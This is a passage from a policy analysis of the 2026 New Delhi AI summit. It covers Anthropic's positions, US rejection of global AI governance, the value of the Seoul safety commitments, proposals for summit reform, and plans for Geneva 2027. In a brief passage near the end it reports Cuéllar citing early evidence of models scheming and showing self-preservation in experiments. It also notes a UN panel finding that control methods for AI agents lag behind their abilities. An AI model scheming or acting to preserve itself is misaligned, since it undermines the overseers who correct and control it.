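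Amodei spoke for about five minutes on 19 February and did not criticise the summit. He began by thanking Narendra Modi for bringing everyone together, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Dario Amodei* (2026). He repeated his forecast that AI would surpass most people at most things within a few years, and he named three risks: the autonomous behaviour of AI models, misuse by individuals and governments, and economic displacement. He said India had an "absolutely central role" in dealing with both the risks and the opportunities, and that as the world's largest democracy it could lead on both security and economic risks.

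He then offered to work with India on testing models for safety and security risks, which national institutes elsewhere were already doing. He saw an even better opportunity in studying AI's economic effects. He also said Anthropic was excited to join the New Delhi company commitments. Anthropic was also helping to build tests of its models in Indian languages. In this speech, at least, the head of a frontier company treated India's priorities and his own worries as parts of one programme.

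The summit's results match the three demands in Anthropic's 2025 statement much less closely. The declaration does nothing to meet the demand that democracies stay ahead in AI. Fortune reported that, alongside the declaration, India joined a group of US partners in AI that already included Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel. That step comes closer to what Anthropic wanted.

On security, the Delhi summit produced neither the enforced openness nor the government help with measuring dangers that he had asked for. His company's offer to test models with India might lead to some of that measurement, but the summit did not oblige other companies to match it.

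Of the three demands, the summit met only the economic one, and only in part. Abhishek Singh had told Transformer before the summit that he hoped companies would share usage data much as Anthropic already did, so that governments could plan training for workers. The resulting pledge extends Anthropic's practice to its competitors, which is a gain. Partnership on AI welcomed the emphasis on usage data as consistent with its own recommendations. But Amodei had wanted governments to do such monitoring themselves, and the pledge leaves them dependent on what companies choose to publish.

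The speech is weak evidence of what Amodei thought of the summit, because he had good reasons to be polite. He was a guest of the Indian government, and Anthropic had opened an office in Bengaluru three days earlier. India was the second-largest market for its Claude.ai service, and its annualised revenue there had doubled since October, according to Anthropic (2026).

Anthropic does not appear to have published an assessment of the Delhi summit like the one it issued after Paris. In an interview released in June, Amodei called the summit "extremely disorganised", The Wire reported, but he was talking about logistics, not safety or inclusion. He was explaining an awkward moment on stage, when Modi told the company heads to hold hands and he and Sam Altman did not. He added that he wasn't singling out India, since all summits with heads of state were like that.

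His later statements about AI in general are more revealing. In September he argued that slowing down could give developers an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability. If developers used that time for alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, they could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong", according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). He was not assessing the Delhi summit, but neither of the commitments Anthropic signed there calls for slowing down.

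## What the disagreement turns on

Critics and defenders of the Delhi summit mostly agree about what it produced. They disagree about why governments left frontier risks out of the declaration and how much the earlier safety commitments had been worth. They also disagree about whether one summit can serve both the few countries that build advanced AI and the many that don't.

### Inclusion or American opposition

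Chatham House and others criticised Delhi's wide programme. Put simply, they argued that negotiators have limited time and every subject on the agenda takes some of it.

Defenders can reply that France had dropped the safety focus a year earlier. India therefore didn't start the shift, but the wide agenda may still be to blame, because the Paris programme was wide too and had inclusion as one of its themes. The two broadest summits did the least about frontier risks, as the critics would expect. But they were also the only two held since Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, so one can't tell from the four summits whether the wide agenda or the change of US administration was responsible.

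Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said in Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI," as Perrigo reported. In June, Jacob Helberg of the State Department told a meeting in Washington that governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Thirty-four other countries joined the United States there in a statement that favoured growth, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

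The administration held to this position in September. Stan (2026) reports in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that a White House official said the United States would press other members of the G20 group of large economies not to create new AI oversight bodies. Later that month, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any global system for controlling superintelligence and saw no grounds for a pause in development, according to a Turkish report, Anadolu Agency's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*.

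By then the United States was fairly isolated. Gold (2026) writes in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", a position that contrasted even with Chinese leader Xi Jinping's. China did not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

American opposition would prevent a binding global agreement whatever the agenda. But the Bletchley declaration and the Seoul commitments weren't binding either, and Brookings thinks the American signature in Delhi might show some openness to voluntary cooperation. The US government also takes an interest in powerful models at home. In May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed safety institute, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before deployment. In June Trump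 signed an order that lets developers volunteer to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release.

American policy explains why the Delhi summit created no obligations, but it doesn't fully explain why the summit's non-binding text didn't mention biological weapons or loss of control. India had some choice about that, and Singh and colleagues wrote that India did not push to include safety.

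The G7 summit in Évian in June 2026 is a useful comparison. It was a small meeting of rich countries, with a few guests such as India and Kenya, and France also invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By Tanner and colleagues' account, the talks about AI there were mainly about child safety, supply chains, incident sharing and infrastructure, so keeping the meeting small did not put frontier risks at its centre.

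The other was the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brought all 193 member states to Geneva in July. Safety was one of its four themes. A UN scientific panel reported there that methods of controlling AI agents lagged behind the agents' growing abilities. Countries could at least hear about the problem at a meeting open to all of them. But scientists wrote the report, and the panel's co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations. Some experts who discussed the dialogue afterwards thought it had stayed abstract.

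The consultations before the dialogue provide better evidence for the critics. They drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, and most other groups put safety first. If governments generally have that preference, a summit that gives more of them a say will probably spend less time on safety. The ranking covers governments as a whole, though, so it can't show that poorer countries are the reason.

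The drafting history of the New Delhi Declaration would settle much of this. The draft of 10 February already had the final wording on security, so the useful evidence would be in earlier drafts. If one of them had a passage on severe risks, it matters whether India, other developing countries or the United States had it removed. If nobody ever proposed one, neither a crowded agenda nor an American veto explains the omission very well, and Anton Leicht's explanation that most governments did not expect AI to become that dangerous is better.

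### What the Seoul commitments were worth

If companies had mostly ignored the Seoul commitments, the Delhi summit gave up little by failing to build on them. IAPS, which called the Delhi commitments a retreat, concedes that the Seoul ones had limited practical effect. Several signatories still hadn't published the safety frameworks they had promised, and companies were inconsistent about transparency and outside evaluation.

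A civil society group checked compliance soon after the deadline of 10 February 2025, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. It found that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, a total of sixteen, which matches the number of original signatories. METR's comparison has a higher figure, twelve published policies, but by then there were twenty signatories. IAPS wrote only "several" in 2026 and gave no new total, so the latest exact figures are getting old.

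A promise to publish is also the easiest to check. It is much harder to check whether a company follows its framework, and a company can rewrite one under pressure, as Anthropic reportedly did in the month of the Delhi summit. Experts at a Brookings forum in July complained that outsiders could see little of how the leading companies manage risk internally, beyond the documents they choose to publish. One of the experts found this more alarming after OpenAI researchers testing unreleased models breached internal data at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

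Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, is one of the very few people who attended all four summits. In an interview (Singh and Cuéllar, 2026, *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next*), he said the Seoul commitments mattered and were a good start, but left the hard questions open. A company could promise to test its models without saying which tests it would run, whether outsiders would take part, how much of the results it would publish, or whom it would tell about a serious incident.

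The commitments may have done more good than a count of frameworks can show. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a memo written before the Paris summit, argued that the early summits had strengthened the safety teams inside AI companies and that other initiatives, such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, had built on the commitments. Cuéllar pointed to laws in California and New York that require some transparency about frontier models. None of this depends on another summit repeating the Seoul commitments, so Delhi did not undo it by leaving them out.

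Velasco and colleagues also thought it mattered that the summits were held regularly. Companies that signed in Seoul had promised to present their risk frameworks in Paris, which gave them a deadline and an audience. Several companies published theirs around that time, but governments at the Delhi summit did not ask the rest to catch up. This was probably a bigger loss than anything missing from the declaration, because governments had found an easy way to hold companies to a voluntary promise and did not use it again for safety.

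The best proof that Seoul worked would be a company delaying or withholding a model because the model had crossed a limit in the company's framework. Balaraman Ravindran noted that by June companies had restricted access to models that were good at finding and exploiting software flaws. This shows that companies will sometimes hold a model back, but not that they would have acted differently without Seoul.

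Companies have had less time to keep the promises they made at Delhi. They have until the Geneva summit in June 2027 to publish the usage data they promised, so none of them is late. Anthropic was publishing such data before it signed, so its competitors' behavior is a better test of whether the promise has any effect. Participants at the Brookings forum in July still wanted more data on how people use AI and expected obstacles to collecting it.

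The Trusted AI Commons had still not opened by June. The declaration describes it as a "non-binding and voluntary collaborative platform", as Basu (2026) noted in Tech Policy Press, so governments that endorsed it have no duty to finish or pay for it. Delhi's promises therefore have the same weakness as Seoul's, though they are much less demanding.

### The two-track proposal

Velasco and her co-authors wanted to keep the summits focused on advanced AI without shutting most countries out. Their January 2025 memo had 30 authors, including Yoshua Bengio, Nicolas Miailhe and several researchers at Chinese institutions, though not all 30 necessarily agreed with every recommendation.

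The plan's first track would cover the governance and safety of advanced AI, meaning systems at least as capable as the most powerful at the time. Its members would be countries that met set criteria, such as having their own AI capabilities, legal authority over leading developers, expert talent or relevant regulation. The leading AI companies would also take part, possibly as observers. The second track would cover AI in the public interest, with a wider group of countries and an agenda set by the host.

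Only first-track countries could bid to host a summit, and they would choose each host. They would also plan the first track's agenda several years ahead, and any political declaration would concentrate on that track's subjects. A small permanent staff would continue the work between summits, and officials and technical experts would hold extra meetings during the year.

The main argument for this arrangement is that other forums already cover the broader questions. According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, Bletchley's focus on extreme risks complemented work on AI's wider effects at the UN, the OECD and the G20. In the memo *The AI Summit Series*, Velasco wanted the summits to align their agenda closely with the work of the AI safety institutes, and warned that adding general topics like misinformation would draw the series into disputes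 about social media.

Proponents of a separate track conceded that it could divide AI governance artificially, but who gets in is a more serious difficulty. A poorer country with no frontier developer and few experts could speak in the second track, but it would have no part in decisions about the systems of concern in the first and could never host. Chatham House gave a similar warning that small groups can reproduce existing inequalities of power. Countries that had just celebrated the first summit in the Global South would be unlikely to welcome such an arrangement.

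The United States and China would also have to want the first track. The memo dates from the month Trump took office, before his administration rejected global governance at two summits in a row. A small group might suit American officials better than a large one, since it could stick to voluntary cooperation on technical matters. But the G7 meeting in Évian suggests that bringing leaders and AI executives together is not enough.

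In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, an update published in July after the Delhi summit, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) again argued for two tracks and a more durable secretariat. They welcomed the growing international engagement but did not want it to come "at the expense of sustained work on frontier AI governance". They blamed the series' limited long-term influence on its informal structure and on leaving each host to set the agenda, a criticism that applies to France as much as to India.

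### Leverage and the "Delhi gap"

Leicht doubts that most countries could influence frontier AI in any format. He told Perrigo in Delhi that only the United States and, to a lesser degree, China produce these systems, so "there isn't any forcing function to coordinate any global conversation". Before the summit, he had proposed in *What AI Summits Are For* that governments use such meetings more modestly, to learn what is coming, work out their national strategies, and make deals over technology and investment.

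Leicht is mainly concerned with middle powers, countries that have no frontier AI of their own but have enough economic or strategic weight to matter beyond their borders. He uses the term "Delhi gap" for the difference between what most of their governments expect from AI and what the frontier companies expect. He considers this gap a practical danger because a government that underestimates AI will make bad bargains.

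A country might, for example, require its public services to use a weaker domestic model and fall behind its rivals. It might spend years on a doomed attempt to reach the frontier. Or it might sell a company that makes chip-manufacturing equipment for a quick profit, without realising that the company was its best source of influence over the AI industry. Leicht also thinks most countries are unprepared for the effects on jobs and public finances. He openly assumes that frontier AI will transform economies and that countries will not be able to do without it. A reader who rejects that assumption has little reason to share his concerns.

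Leicht's argument also poses a problem for the inclusion case. The Future of Life Institute wanted India and other large markets to use their buying power to demand safety tests. Leicht accepts that governments now have the stronger bargaining position because AI companies compete for their contracts, but he expects this to change. AI agents need a lot of computing power, and if it becomes scarce, countries may have to compete for access. In that case, the institute's plan would have worked best early on, when governments were least interested in it.

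Some signs of this have already appeared. Several participants in the July forum discussed Pax Silica, an American-led group that tries to secure supplies of chips and minerals. They said that after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, many member countries wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models. But some firms were turning to Chinese models where American ones were less accessible or too expensive. Buyers keep some bargaining power as long as they have that alternative, though losing a sale to a less careful competitor doesn't make anyone safer.

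Leicht proposes that middle powers control something the AI industry needs and trade it for access to frontier models and a share of the income. He would begin with South Korea, Japan and Canada. A country in that position could also ask for safety tests, though Leicht doesn't present his proposal as a safety policy. If a group of such countries made a frontier company change how it tests or releases a model, his claim that the rest of the world lacks leverage would look much weaker.

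### Keeping a forum for a crisis

The unnamed governance expert told Transformer that a summit that achieves little may still be worth holding if governments will need it later. The series is set to continue, with Switzerland hosting in 2027 and the United Arab Emirates in 2028, Swissinfo reported. The UN dialogue's future is less certain because its mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

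But the summits would not help much in an emergency that began between them, because they take place only about once a year and each host assembles its own team. The insurance argument works only if officials can also convene between summits, which is a good reason to want the permanent staff that Velasco and colleagues proposed, even without their two tracks.

Chatham House wanted a different kind of preparation because it thought a global AI crisis might arrive before governments had built effective rules. It urged people who care about governance to plan how they would first handle the disruption and then use it to get better rules adopted. It hoped that states such as Singapore, Brazil or Switzerland would sponsor proposals from the smaller meetings it preferred. On this view, a crowded summit is a reasonable place to adopt policies but a poor one for inventing them, and Delhi had few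 finished proposals on frontier risks to adopt.

Cuéllar gave the warmest assessment of Delhi among people who worry about losing control of AI. He argued that people won't join a global conversation about AI's risks if it leaves out what they hope to gain from the technology, so he didn't think the attention to crops, public services and jobs diluted the safety agenda. Earlier summits had drawn decision-makers and specialists, but in Delhi he also met students, young professionals and startup founders who were trying to work out what AI meant for their lives.

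He has some institutional interest in the summit's reputation, because Carnegie India is part of the organisation he leads. But he acknowledged that, despite the summit series, nobody can yet be certain that developers run pre-deployment tests on every frontier model that could help someone make a biological, chemical or cyber weapon. He also thought people were not taking loss of control seriously enough, and cited early evidence of models scheming and, in controlled experiments, showing signs of self-preservation.

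Cuéllar answered critics who call the summits photo opportunities by saying that international progress often looks like that for years. One of his examples was the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Velasco and colleagues also cited the protocol, but argued that it succeeded partly because its scope was so clear. Both can be right about the history. The protocol supports patience with imperfect meetings, but its clear scope makes it a poor precedent for a meeting with seven themes.

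### Plans for Geneva

The next summit is on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives its theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The summit's two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity "for all" and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". The government put Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of CERN, in charge of preparations and promised that sponsors would not influence the agenda.

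The announcement does not mention frontier AI, weapons or loss of control. "Safe use" could cover some misuse, but the phrase fits poorly with the risk that a system might escape control inside the company that built it, before any customer has used it. In July, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions as threats from AI, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). He also said Switzerland wanted to emphasise the participation of developing countries.

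Switzerland, a rich European country, has left frontier risks off its list of summit priorities, so the omission doesn't require a host from the Global South. But the Swiss have also kept much of Delhi's emphasis on inclusion, which critics could see as proof that the wide agenda has become permanent. A session in which the Seoul signatories had to account for their safety frameworks would be good evidence against that view, and it would fit easily under the heading of trust.

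There is still time to add one, because the Swiss communications office has left the framework open to new developments and plans a series of preparatory events, according to BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Some Swiss politicians want the summit to go beyond the announced themes. Gerhard Andrey, a member of parliament, wrote in November that AI systems were growing more powerful within weeks and months, and that the summit must not end with just a nice group photo (*Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen*, 2026).
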